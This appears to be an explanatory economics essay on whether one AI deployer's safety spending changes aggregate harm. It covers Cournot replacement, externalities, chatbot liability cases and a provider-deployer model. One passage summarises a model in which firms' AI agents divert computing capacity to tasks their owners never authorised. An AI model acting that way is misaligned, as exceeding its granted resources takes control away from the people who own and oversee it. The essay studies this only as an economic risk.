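# Whether individual deployers' safety choices matter for aggregate AI risk

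## What it means for one deployer's safety choice to matter

A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system in a product or in its own operations, usually one built on another company's model. Deployers decide how thoroughly to test the system, what it may do without a person's approval and how quickly to correct its errors, and those decisions affect how often it harms someone. It is much less clear whether one such decision, by one firm among thousands, changes the total harm AI causes. In a market with many sellers, rivals may take any business a careful firm gives up, and some dangers may depend on what all firms do together and hardly at all on any one of them.

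AI already has many deployers. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most businesses are small, so most deployers probably are as well, though large firms are considerably more likely to use AI.

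### A travel agency and its chatbot

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of competing travel agencies, each of which can put a customer service chatbot on its website. The agency buys access to the underlying language model from a provider, the firm that builds it. A customer asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, and the chatbot's answer includes legal advice that nobody qualified has checked. Bots that make bookings can do more direct damage. *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a post by the law firm Morgan Lewis on liability for such bots, describes a hypothetical traveller who has a flight to Rome and a nonrefundable hotel room in Naples, Florida, instead of Naples, Italy.

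Safety spending is anything the agency spends to make such errors rarer or less costly. It might train the model further on its own customer records, hire people to test it, or limit what the bot may do. One cheap measure, which Morgan Lewis suggests for nonrefundable bookings, is to make the customer confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms before the purchase goes through.

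The European Union's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. The agency fits that definition, but the Act's "provider" includes any firm that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, so an agency with its own branded chatbot could be both. Economists instead classify firms by their position in the supply chain, with the builder of the model upstream and the agencies downstream, which is more useful for working out who responds to whom.

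The Act and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) both define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Aggregate risk is the total expected harm from all the deployers in a market. If 100,000 customers each face a one-in-fifty chance of a $400 mistake, the aggregate risk is $800,000.

### Three questions

To ask whether the agency's safety spending matters is to ask at least three things:

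- Does it change the harm that the agency's own users suffer?
- Does it change the total harm, once rivals and prices have responded?
- Does the agency gain enough from it to do it unprompted?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how far the interests of a user and a firm can differ. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for its chatbot's information and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The chatbot's accuracy mattered to Moffatt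 but had almost no effect on the airline's accounts, and the airline owed even this sum only because he had kept a screenshot and pressed his claim for more than a year.

The effect on total harm is harder to see in a single case, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 100 agencies serve 1,000 customers each, and every agency's chatbot misleads 2% of its customers, costing each of them $400. One agency considers paying $3,000 for testing that would halve its chatbot's error rate. If its customers stay, ten fewer of them lose $400, and the harm to its users falls by $4,000. But the agency may raise its price to cover the testing, and some customers may leave for cheaper rivals. Those rivals then expand to make up for what the agency stops selling, which economists call replacement. Customers may also notice the better chatbot and switch to the agency.

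| What customers do | Agency's customers afterwards | Harm to them | Harm across the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency does no testing | 1,000 | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| It tests, and nobody moves | 1,000 | $4,000 | $796,000 |
| It tests, and 300 leave for rivals | 700 | $2,800 | $797,200 |
| It tests, and 200 join from rivals | 1,200 | $4,800 | $795,200 |
| It tests, and everyone leaves | 0 | $0 | $800,000 |

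As long as the rivals' chatbots stay at 2%, the total falls by $4 for every customer the agency still serves. Replacement therefore shrinks the benefit, but eliminates it only if all the customers leave. If the rivals' chatbots instead misled 3% of customers and half of the agency's customers left, the testing would prevent five errors among those who stayed, but there would be five extra errors among those who left. Total harm would be unchanged, and any further departures would increase it.

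Suppose the agency compensates one in ten of the customers its chatbot misleads. If no customers switch agencies, testing saves it $400 and costs $3,000, so it has no reason to test, even though the agency and its customers together would be $1,000 better off. But if customers can recognise a safer chatbot, testing could attract new ones. At a profit of $20 a booking, 200 new customers would bring in $4,000, which is more than the testing costs.

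A firm can also have a good reason to make a choice that doesn't reduce total harm. The agency could set its chatbot to refuse all questions about visas. This costs little, removes a source of complaints, and stops the chatbot from giving users bad visa advice. But if those users ask a rival's equally unreliable chatbot instead, total harm stays the same.

### Equilibrium and price-taking

To work out what happens after everyone has responded, economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. If no customers in the example react to quality or price, it is an equilibrium for nobody to test, because an agency that tested alone would be $2,600 worse off. In that equilibrium, $100,000 of possible net benefit is lost across the hundred agencies. The effect of one firm's choice on the total is the difference between the outcome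 the market settles into if the firm tests and the outcome it settles into if the firm does not.

Many of these models also assume price-taking, where each firm sells so little that it treats the market price as given when choosing its output and spending. The nineteenth-century French economist Augustin Cournot called such a producer's output "inappreciable", meaning that all of it could vanish without noticeably changing the price. The modern limiting case is the atomistic firm, one of a continuum of firms that each have exactly zero effect on prices.

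Knowing that a firm is a price-taker, too small to affect market prices, tells us very little about the harm it can do. For example, a travel agency that cannot change the price of a package holiday can still mislead twenty people.

### Why firms may spend too little

An externality is a harm or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and does not affect the firm's profit. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, reported a small but clear example. An AI-generated blog post on the Tasmania Tours site recommended nonexistent hot springs near the town of Weldborough. The owner of the local hotel, who had no part in the tour business, was soon getting about five calls a day from people looking for the springs, and two or three more turned up. The tour company had outsourced its marketing. The company's owner normally read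 each post before publication but was abroad for this one, and said the company needed constant new material to "compete with the big boys".

The company bore some of the harm itself. It described the damage to its reputation as "soul-destroying", so it had reason to wish that someone had checked the post. Damage to reputation can make a firm bear part of the harm it causes others, but only when people can tell which firm was responsible.

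Harm to a firm's own customers can also be partly external. Morgan Lewis notes that the terms of such services often cap liability at the price of the service, and that a refund doesn't cover a last-minute replacement room that costs three times as much.

Bengio and colleagues' report comes closest to an official statement of the problem. Over 100 experts guided it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In discussing market failures, Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Many of the harms fall on third parties. Their example is AI-generated intimate imagery, which causes victims psychological and social harm that the developer does not bear, so the cost of developing the product does not reflect the full harm to society. A company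 that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Liability law may not correct these incentives, because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and it is hard to trace a harm to a specific design choice.

These arguments concern whether a firm has enough incentive of its own to spend on safety. They don't establish how much total risk would fall if one firm spent more anyway. The remark about less cautious rivals gives some reason to doubt that it would fall much, since rivals who take the firm's market share would replace some of the risk it removed. Most of the discussion is also about companies that develop models. A travel agency that deploys one faces the same kinds of incentive on a much smaller scale and has less control over the model.

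How strong the private incentive looks depends largely on what an economist counts. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the deployer money, through lost reputation or regulatory penalties, which gives it a motive to prevent them. But Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds up profits and the value consumers get from their purchases, and does not directly include the harm accidents do to consumers. Safety spending that is excessive by that measure might still be too low for the people who receive the bad advice.

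### Harms that add up and losses in common

Bad travel advice harms each user separately, so an agency's share of the total harm is the harm to its own customers. If no customers switch agencies, halving that harm removes $4,000 whether the agency has ten rivals or ten thousand, though the $4,000 is a smaller percentage of the total in a larger market. Tsoy's analysis covers lower-impact errors like these and leaves out catastrophic risks.

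A common loss, by contrast, comes from a single event that harms the whole economy or market, whoever caused it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity to tasks the owners never authorised. In the model, the more capacity agents divert across all firms, the more likely a common event that destroys part of the economy's output. This event harms a firm that keeps its own agents under perfect control as much as it harms a careless one.

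Some harms lie between the two. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Such a fault still harms individual users, but it harms them at the same time, and no single deployer introduced it.

### The sceptical claim and the reply

The sceptical claim is that a firm too small to affect the market cannot affect the risk the market poses. If the careful agency serves fewer people, others will serve them instead, with chatbots that probably run on the same few models. Some AI companies already reason in a related way about new models. They judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If everyone else's product is just as dangerous, the added risk may be close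 to zero.

In Pinter's model, the probability of a common loss depends on the total diversion across a continuum of firms, so no single firm affects it. Owners consider their exposure to the loss when deciding how much AI capacity to install, but they take its probability as given, which is correct within the model. Pinter still treats the result as an externality because the owners' choices together determine the probability that each takes as given.

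The opposing claim is that a small share of a large harm is still a harm. Real firms are small, but not infinitely small. Suppose that 10,000 firms would share equally in a loss of $10 billion, and that one firm's extra care, costing $3,000, lowers the chance of that loss by one in a million. The expected loss falls by $10,000, more than three times the cost of the care. The firm's own share of this gain is $1, so it has no financial reason to take the extra care, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost.

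The chance of a loss need not respond so smoothly to each choice. A booking network might cope with fifty malfunctioning agents and collapse at fifty-one. One agency's choice then decides the outcome only if exactly fifty other agents are malfunctioning. Economists call such a choice pivotal. The sceptic will stress how rarely a firm is in that position, and the opponent will answer that the whole loss is at stake when it is.

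A firm's size alone cannot settle the disagreement. For harms that add up, the sceptic is right only if a careful firm loses most of its business and rivals take over nearly all of what it loses. For common losses, much depends on how the danger changes when one more firm is careful. The evidence on this is so thin that Pinter asked AI models for plausible values to put numbers on the model.

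## Cournot's model and the effect of the number of firms

When a careful firm gives up business, the amount its rivals pick up depends on how they compete. The oldest model for calculating this amount comes from Augustin Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). In his model, firms sell an identical product, each decides how much to sell, and the total quantity determines the price. Tsoy's travel agencies compete in the same way. Cournot showed that the price falls as the number of producers grows, and then examined the limit, which he called "unlimited competition".

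Cournot defined the limit of competition as the point where each producer's output is "inappreciable" compared with both the market's total output and the sensitivity of demand, meaning the number of units by which sales drop when the price rises by one unit of currency. A firm that small cannot noticeably move the price. Cournot believed that a great many products, including the most important ones, already met this condition.

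### The linear case

Suppose the price is a − Q, where Q is total output and a is the price at which nobody buys. There are n firms, and each pays c for every unit it produces. A firm selling q units earns q(a − Q − c). One more unit brings in the margin, a − Q − c, but it also lowers the price by 1 on each of the q units the firm already sells. The firm therefore stops expanding when the margin equals its own output:

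q = a − Q − c

All the firms face the same condition, so they all sell the same amount. Substituting Q = nq gives

q = (a − c)/(n + 1) and Q = n(a − c)/(n + 1).

The margin on each unit is also (a − c)/(n + 1), so it shrinks as the number of firms grows. Osborne works through a case with a = 120 and c = 30 in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*. Two firms would sell 30 units each at a price of 60. Nine firms would sell 9 units each at a price of 39, and with very many firms the price falls almost to the cost of 30.

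Now let one firm hold its output at some level x, below what would be most profitable. The other n − 1 firms adjust until each one's margin again equals its output. Their joint output R then satisfies R = (n − 1)(a − c − x − R), which gives

R = (n − 1)(a − c − x)/n.

For every unit the firm withholds, its rivals together sell (n − 1)/n of a unit more, so the market total falls by only 1/n of a unit. Rivals replace 50% of the withheld output in a market with two firms, 90% with ten firms, and 99% with a hundred.

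Rivals replace less than the whole unit under much weaker assumptions than straight-line demand. *Horizontal Mergers* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1990) bases its analysis of mergers on how firms outside the merger change their output. *Welfare Analysis of Horizontal Mergers* (Georgiadis) derives the underlying rule that if a firm's rivals jointly cut output, the firm expands, but by less than they cut. This holds when extra output from rivals makes it less attractive for a firm to expand, and when marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) does not fall faster than the price does. *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019) proves a similar result for a broad class of models. Under these conditions, total output falls when one firm sells less, although with many firms the fall may be very small.

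Safety spending usually works through cost. If one firm's unit cost rises by d, its condition becomes q = a − Q − c − d while its rivals' conditions stay the same. Adding up all n conditions and solving shows that

- the firm's own output falls by nd/(n + 1),
- each rival's output rises by d/(n + 1), and
- total output falls by d/(n + 1).

The lecture slides *Horizontal mergers* give total output for firms with different costs as (na − the sum of all unit costs) / (n + 1), so total output depends on unit costs only through their sum. Shaffer and Salant, in *Unequal treatment of identical agents in cournot equilibrium*, point out that revenue and consumers' gains also stay the same however a given sum of costs is divided among the firms. But the division can matter a great deal for harm, because it determines which firms make the sales.

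### Selling less and selling more safely

Suppose each unit sold causes harm h, so that total harm is hQ when all firms are alike. A firm can cause less harm by selling fewer units or by lowering the h of the units it sells. Rivals replace (n − 1)/n of the units it withholds, but they have no reason to respond to a lower h unless it changes the firm's costs or what buyers will pay. The chatbot that refuses visa questions is an example of selling fewer units, and the agency that tests its chatbot is an example of lowering h.

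This example uses illustrative numbers that aren't taken from any study. It assumes that a − c = 100 and h = 1, and that one firm halves its harm per unit at an extra cost of 1 per unit. Harm is measured in its own units, such as wrong answers, so its size doesn't show whether halving it is worth the cost.

With ten firms, each sells 9.09 units at first and total harm is 90.9. After the change, the careful firm sells 8.18 units and causes 4.09 units of harm. Its nine rivals sell 9.18 units each and together cause 82.64 units of harm. Total harm falls 4.6%, to 86.7. It would have fallen 5% if the safety had cost nothing, so rivals undo only about a twelfth of the benefit.

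With a hundred firms, each sells 0.99 units at a margin of 0.99, which is less than the cost of the safety measure, so the careful firm's output falls to zero. The other 99 firms expand to one unit each, and total harm falls by about 0.01%, from 99.01 to 99.

| What changes | Fall in total harm, 10 firms | Fall in total harm, 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| One firm sells half as much | 0.5% | 0.005% |
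| One firm halves h at no cost | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| One firm halves h at a unit cost of 1 | 4.6% | 0.01% |
| Every firm halves h at a unit cost of 1 | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The first two rows show that a free halving of h does exactly n times as much good as a halving of sales. In the ten-firm market, halving h at a unit cost of 1 costs the firm 19% of its profit, while halving output costs it 47%. Because both reduce profit, the firm would not make either choice for profit alone.

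The poor result in the hundred-firm market comes mostly from the thin margin. Grossmann gives the general condition that a firm produces only if the market price exceeds its unit cost. In this example, the firm survives if d is less than (a − c)/n, so it can bear a cost of just under 10 with ten firms and just under 1 with a hundred. If the measure cost 0.1 instead of 1, the careful firm in the hundred-firm market would stay in business and total harm would fall by 0.45%. Since the firm initially causes 1% of the harm, it would have removed nearly half of its share, much as the firm with nine rivals did. Adding firms necessarily reduces each one's share and also makes safety harder to afford.

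The last row of the table is very different because the price adjusts when every firm pays. With a hundred firms, the price rises by 0.99, which covers nearly all of the extra cost, and each firm's sales fall by just 1%. Cournot had noticed the same asymmetry when costs fall. If only one producer's costs fall, that producer earns more, with no perceptible effect on the total quantity or the price, but if all producers' costs fall, the price may drop so much that each of them earns less than before. A firm's refusal to pay for safety when its competitors don't is therefore poor evidence that firms could not afford it if they all paid.

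Restraint can also raise total harm if the rivals that replace the withheld output cause more harm per unit. In this model, this happens when their harm per unit is more than n/(n − 1) times that of the firm that withholds. With ten firms, the rivals would have to be about 11% more harmful per unit, and with a hundred firms, about 1%.

### Small beside the market, but not small

In the example, a firm sells about nine units when it has nine competitors but only about one when it has 99, because demand stays constant as the number of firms grows. Real markets with many firms usually have many customers too. Serrano (2023), in *Comment on Nomidis "Revisiting Cournot and Neoclassical Economics"*, uses three short examples to show how much the assumption about demand matters. All have constant unit costs and differ only in how demand grows with n.

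| Price | One firm's output as n grows | Price approaches | Harm one firm removes by halving h at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − Q | shrinks to zero | c | shrinks to zero |
| a − Q/n | approaches a − c | c | approaches h(a − c)/2 |
| na − Q | approaches a | a + c | approaches ha/2 |

The last column is an addition to Serrano's results. When the price is a − Q, the market approaches perfect competition because each firm's output shrinks toward zero, which Serrano considers an unconvincing reason. When the price is a − Q/n, the market grows with the number of firms, so each firm's share of total output shrinks toward zero but its own output does not. With a − c = 100 and a hundred firms, each firm sells 99 units, and a firm that halves its harm per unit at no cost removes 49.5 units of harm. With a million firms, it removes 50, though that is a tiny share of the total.

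When price equals na − Q, it does not approach cost as the number of firms grows. Each firm is again a vanishing fraction of the market, so it meets the first of Cournot's two comparisons, but it fails the second. Demand falls by only one unit when the price rises by 1, and the firm sells about a units, so removing its output would raise the price by about a if rivals kept their output the same. The firm keeps a margin of about a on each unit, however many competitors it has.

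A firm's margin determines whether it can afford the safety measure. When the price is a − Q/n, the margin is still (a − c)/(n + 1), and a unit cost of 1 still drives a firm with 99 rivals out of business. Its exit reduces total harm by about 1 unit, whereas adopting the measure would reduce it by nearly 50 if the measure were free. When the price is na − Q, with a = 100 and very many firms, the same cost reduces the firm's sales from about 100 units to 99, and total harm falls by about 49.5. The number of competitors is therefore of little use in predicting how much a deployer's safety choice matters unless we also know its margin.

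Economists have proved Cournot's limit under fairly general conditions. Novshek (1983), in *Perfectly Competitive Markets as the Limits of Cournot Markets*, showed that total output in every Cournot equilibrium approaches the perfectly competitive level as firms become ever smaller relative to demand, provided that costs and demand converge smoothly to those of a limiting market. Novshek and Sonnenschein (1987), in *General Equilibrium with Free Entry*, survey this literature, including work by Andreu Mas-Colell, and define perfect competition as firms being arbitrarily small relative to their markets. One way to reach this limit is to add identical copies of every consumer, so that a market with room for three firms has room for six when its consumers are doubled and nine when they are tripled. Each firm stays the same size while the market grows, as in Serrano's market with price a − Q/n.

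These theorems concern total market output, and their margin of error is about as large as one firm's output. Osborne's version assumes that anyone can open a firm and that average cost is lowest at an output of y*. Total output in a Cournot equilibrium then lies between the competitive total and that total minus y*. If y* is small relative to the market, the outcome is nearly competitive. But because the range is as wide as one firm's output, the theorem doesn't settle whether rivals replace all of what a departing firm sold or none of it. Novshek's sharper bound, for firms with U-shaped average costs, is likewise proportional to the size of a firm. Finding out how much rivals replace requires looking at their costs.

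Novshek also gives an example in which the limit fails. Demand is 3 minus the price, and almost all firms have steeply rising costs, but one firm in each market can produce any amount at a cost of 1 per unit. As the number of firms grows, that firm becomes a negligible proportion of them but still makes half of all sales, and total output can approach 4/3 instead of the competitive level of 1. A market with thousands of small deployers may contain such a firm, and its safety choices would matter far more than one would expect from the number of firms.

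### What weakens replacement

The replacement formula assumes that rivals can produce more at the same unit cost. Cournot assumed instead that under unlimited competition each producer's marginal cost must rise with its output, because nothing else would stop a producer with no influence on the price from expanding forever.

Rising costs change the result considerably. Take the market with price a − Q/n, and let a firm's marginal cost be c + kq, so that k measures how steeply cost rises. Solving the rivals' conditions as before shows that they replace

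(n − 1)/(n(1 + k))

of a withheld unit. When k = 0 this is the familiar (n − 1)/n. When k = 1, rivals replace 45% of the unit with ten firms, 49.5% with a hundred, and never more than half however many there are. Their costs go up as they expand, so they stop well before they have filled the gap.

This is a difficulty for the sceptic, who argues that a firm has no influence on harm because it has none on price. With a hundred firms and k = 1, withholding one unit raises the price by about 0.005, which nobody would notice. But buyers in this market purchase 100 fewer units for each rise of 1 in the price, so total sales still fall by about half of what the firm withholds.

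Capacity limits are an extreme case of rising cost. Cournot showed that when some producers are already making as much as they can, only the others adjust their output. In the linear model with constant costs, if r rivals have room to expand, they replace r/(r + 1) of a withheld unit. One such rival replaces half of it, even if eight others are in the market at full capacity. Capacity limits may not often prevent replacement among AI deployers. A travel agency's chatbot can probably handle another thousand conversations at little extra cost, although the hotels it books may run out of rooms.

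Rivals also replace less of what a careful firm withholds when products differ, because some of its customers do not consider a rival's product a good enough substitute. If each unit a rival sells lowers a firm's price by only half as much as a unit of its own, rivals in a ten-firm market replace 75% of a withheld unit, compared with 90% for identical products. This effect shrinks as the number of firms grows, provided every product competes equally with every other. With a hundred firms, rivals replace 97%.

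Differentiation may do more good by protecting margins. In *Cournot, Bertrand or Chamberlin*, Parenti, Sidorov and colleagues (2015) showed that even an unlimited number of firms need not drive prices down to marginal cost. Firms keep a positive margin if consumers still value variety when they consume very little of each product. Otherwise, products become close to perfect substitutes as the number of firms grows, and margins vanish. Parenti and colleagues measure this taste for variety with a number between 0 and 1. At a constant value of 0.2, their formula for quantity competition gives a margin of 28% of the price with ten firms and 20.1% with a thousand. An agency in such a market could pay for a good deal of testing without closing.

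If buyers will pay for safety, a careful firm can take sales from its rivals instead of losing them. When halving h makes customers willing to pay v more for the firm's product, only the net cost d − v enters the calculation. In the earlier ten-firm illustration, with d = 1 and v = 2, the careful firm grows from 9.09 units to 10, its rivals shrink to 9 each, and total harm falls by 5.4%, more than if the safety had been free and unnoticed. The careful firm's profit rises by 21%. In the hundred-firm market, it doubles its sales, and total harm falls by 1%, as much as the firm originally caused. The effect on sales is larger there because thin margins magnify a small advantage, as they do a small disadvantage. Anderson and colleagues find the same pattern in a standard model of price competition between differentiated products, where an improvement in one firm's quality increases its market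 share and reduces its rivals' profits. These results depend on customers being able to recognise the safer product.

Some safety measures lower the firm's own costs, which makes d negative in the same arithmetic. Fewer wrong bookings, for example, mean fewer refunds and fewer complaint calls. If those savings exceed the cost of the testing, the firm has a financial reason to test, and it expands at its rivals' expense. Liability has a similar effect, since a firm that must compensate the people it misleads saves money by misleading fewer of them.

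### Competition in prices

In Cournot's model, a firm takes its rivals' quantities as given. The economist Irving Fisher objected in 1898, in a review that Serrano quotes, that a firm more naturally assumes its rivals' prices will stay fixed. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had proposed this assumption in 1883, and models of price competition are now named after him. Travel agencies post prices, so Bertrand's assumption is relevant to them.

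When firms compete on price and sell identical products, replacement becomes much stronger. Even two firms will undercut each other until the price equals unit cost. If a third firm spends d per unit on safety and has to charge more, it loses every customer, while the other two go on selling at the old price, so the total does not fall. A firm in such a market can keep a safety measure only if the measure pays for itself. Price competition can therefore produce with three firms the complete replacement that Cournot's linear model reaches only in the limit.

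With differentiated products, the conclusion is nearly the opposite. A firm that raises its price to cover safety keeps some of its customers, and its rivals, now under less pressure, raise their prices too. Anderson and colleagues describe this contrast for mergers, which also lead the merging firms to sell less. Under quantity competition, the other firms expand and offset part of the change, while under price competition their responses reinforce it. Rivals still gain some of the careful firm's customers, but fewer than if they had not raised their prices, and some customers stop buying altogether. But price competition also leaves a smaller margin to pay for safety. With a taste for variety of 0.2 and ten firms, the formula of Parenti and colleagues gives a margin of 21.7% of the price, compared with 28% under quantity competition. The two margins converge as the number of firms grows.

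Which assumption fits better depends largely on capacity. *Cost Variations in a Differentiated Good Oligopoly* (2023) uses an analysis by David Kreps and José Scheinkman to argue that Cournot's model is reasonable for industries with capacity constraints. That describes an airline with a set number of seats better than a chatbot service that can serve any number of customers, so for chatbots it matters whether customers see much difference between services.

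### New firms

So far the number of firms has been constant, but a gap in the market may also attract new firms. Anderson and colleagues add a fringe of very small firms that enter as long as they can cover a given entry cost. An entrant's profit depends on the total activity of the firms it competes with. Firms keep entering until that profit equals the entry cost, which happens at only one level of total activity. So if an established firm sells less, new firms enter until total activity returns to that level.

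When firms sell identical products and compete on quantity, total activity is total output, so in the long run newcomers replace everything a firm withholds, however many large firms the market has. This result requires that some fringe firms are active both before and after the change, and that new ones can enter on the same terms as the old. If entrants need something scarce, such as a licence or experienced staff, replacement will again be partial.

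However, free entry does not restore the old total harm. Anderson and colleagues note that consumers can be better off even when total output is unchanged, if output shifts toward firms that pollute less. The same applies to safer output. Suppose a firm sells 9 units that each cause a harm of 1, then halves the harm per unit and, because of the cost, sells only 8. Newcomers supply the missing unit. If that unit is as harmful as the firm's used to be, total harm falls from 9 to 5. The newcomers' unit would have to cause five times as much harm as each of the firm's old units to cancel the improvement.

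## Models in which deployers share one model provider

In the calculations so far, each firm chooses its own harm per unit. A deployer that builds on another firm's model controls only part of that harm, because all of the provider's customers start from the same model. Safety spending by the provider can substitute for safety spending by the deployer, and vice versa. One firm's choice may therefore change what other firms in its supply chain do, as well as what its rivals sell.

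Two 2026 papers on this setup reach different conclusions about minimum safety rules. Tsoy, the source of the earlier travel agency example, models many competing deployers and finds that such rules never lower safety. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences) mostly studies a single deployer and finds that a weak rule aimed at that deployer can make the final product less safe. Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about who bears the burden when the provider does less safety work.

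### Tsoy's four stages

In Tsoy's model one provider serves m deployers. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data to train its model on.
2. The provider and each deployer bargain over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers compete in quantities, as in Cournot's model.

At every stage the firms know what has already happened and anticipate what will follow. The deployers' products are imperfect substitutes. If deployer i sells q_i units to each consumer, its price is

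p_i = 1 − q_i − γ × (the sum of its rivals' quantities),

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the products are more alike. There are M consumers, and the unit of money is the highest price that anyone would pay.

With the AI system in use, a deployer's cost per unit is

c = a + b/(effective safety data)^β.

Here a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that training cannot prevent. The second term is the cost of avoidable accidents, which depends on b and falls as data accumulate, at a rate set by β. With β = 1, doubling the data halves this cost. Tsoy takes this form from neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grow.

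A deployer's effective safety data equal k + n^ρ, where k is the number of examples it collects itself. The provider's investment is also measured in examples, and n is that investment plus one for the model's baseline safety. (In the Cournot calculations, n was the number of firms, which is m here.) The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general examples transfer to the deployer's particular task. If ρ = ½, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of the deployer's own. But the provider's examples help every deployer, whereas a deployer's own examples help only itself.

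Accidents cost the deployers money but cost the provider nothing, so the provider cares about safety only because deployers will pay more for a safer model. If accidents cost deployers nothing, b is zero and neither the provider nor the deployers spend anything on safety.

### How much a deployer spends

Let A be the profit a deployer gains for each unit by which its cost per sale falls, and let λ be what it pays for one safety example. With x units of effective data, avoidable accidents cost it Ab/x^β, so one more example is worth βAb/x^(β+1). The deployer stops buying when that value falls to λ, which happens at

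k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

This is the total the deployer wants, whoever supplies it. It makes up whatever the provider has left undone:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

When the provider contributes one more unit of effective data, each deployer therefore contributes exactly one unit less, until it contributes none.

The number of firms enters through A, which Tsoy approximates as

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq* / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))], with q* = (1 − a − w)/(2 + γ(m − 1)).

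Here w is the provider's cost of running the model for each unit sold, and q* is the amount each deployer would sell to each consumer with a perfectly trained model. When m is large, q* is close to (1 − a − w)/(γm), and the factor multiplying Mq* approaches 2/(2 − γ). So A is roughly 2M(1 − a − w)/((2 − γ)γm), which is inversely proportional to m, and k_m shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(1+β)). Doubling the number of deployers therefore cuts k_m by about 29% when β = 1 and about 37% when β = ½.

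A deployer with more rivals spends less on safety because it serves fewer customers, while a safety example costs the same however many customers the chatbot serves. *Innovation and Competitive Pressure* (Vives, 2008) found that, across a range of market structures, each firm's investment in cutting costs also tends to fall as firms are added and to rise with the size of the market. Both effects appear in Tsoy's formula. If M grows in proportion to m, as in Serrano's market where the price is a − Q/n, then A approaches a constant and k_m stops falling. Having many rivals therefore reduces a deployer's safety spending only to the extent that it reduces the deployer's sales.

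Vives also found that firms spend more when their products are closer substitutes, provided that average demand for each product does not shrink. In Tsoy's demand function, average demand does shrink as γ rises. With ten firms, k_m falls until γ reaches about 0.9, then rises.

### When the provider decides for everyone

Bargaining gives the provider a share φ of what each deployer gains from using the model, after subtracting what the deployer will spend on safety. Suppose the provider supplies one more unit of effective data while the deployers are still buying their own. Each of the m deployers saves λ, and the provider recovers φλ from each of them. If deployers pay a flat subscription and each of the provider's examples costs λ_p, the provider's best choice is

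n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)).

This grows with the number of deployers, while the total that each deployer wants shrinks. Eventually n^ρ exceeds k_m and the deployers stop spending. From then on, extra data from the provider prevent accidents instead of saving deployers the cost of examples, and the provider's return on them falls faster.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to invented numbers. It sets γ, ρ and φ to ½ and β to 1, assumes that an example costs the provider the same as it costs a deployer, and scales k_m to equal 1,000 in a market with ten deployers.

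| Deployers | Total each wants (k_m) | Supplied by provider (n^ρ) | Added by each deployer (k*) | Effective safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,501 | 1 | 1,500 | 1,501 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 997.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 368 | 25 | 343 | 368 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 152 | 0 | 152 |

Deployers stop adding data once the market has about 600 firms. In smaller markets, their contributions determine how safe the product is, and extra spending by the provider only replaces theirs. If an auditor made the provider in the hundred-firm market supply 125 units instead of 25, each deployer would cut its own contribution from 343 to 243. The total would stay at 368, and users would notice no difference. In larger markets, the provider's choice determines safety for everyone. The total then stays near 152 however many more firms join, because the firms share one market and their combined losses from accidents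 hardly grow. Avoidable accidents per unit sold are more than six times as frequent with a thousand deployers as with ten.

One of the thousand deployers could still halve avoidable accidents for its own customers by adding 152 examples of its own, which would cut the market total by about 0.05%. It would lose money, though not a ruinous amount, since its first example would return about 61 cents per dollar spent. The provider could double everyone's effective data with about 69 extra examples per deployer, whereas each deployer acting alone would need 152.

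A small deployer also has some influence through the provider. In Tsoy's appendix, where firms can differ, the provider's investment depends on the total cost of accidents to all its customers. If one of the thousand deployers in the example above begins to lose 10% more money from each accident, the provider supplies enough extra data to reduce avoidable accidents by one part in 30,000 across all thousand products. This prevents as many accidents as making that deployer's own product 3.3% safer would, regardless of the number of deployers, as long as they all leave safety to the provider. The provider must also know what accidents cost each customer and charge accordingly, which seems more plausible for a large bank than for a travel agency paying the list price.

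The provider still spends less than would be best for the industry, because it keeps only the share φ of the gains. In this example, a provider with half the bargaining power supplies half the effective data that would maximise total profit while deployers are adding their own data. The deployers would gain jointly by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has invested. Deployers that switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, lose even this incomplete arrangement. In the thousand-firm market, effective data would fall from 152 to 118 if all deployers switched to a free model with no added safety training.

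### Competition and overspending

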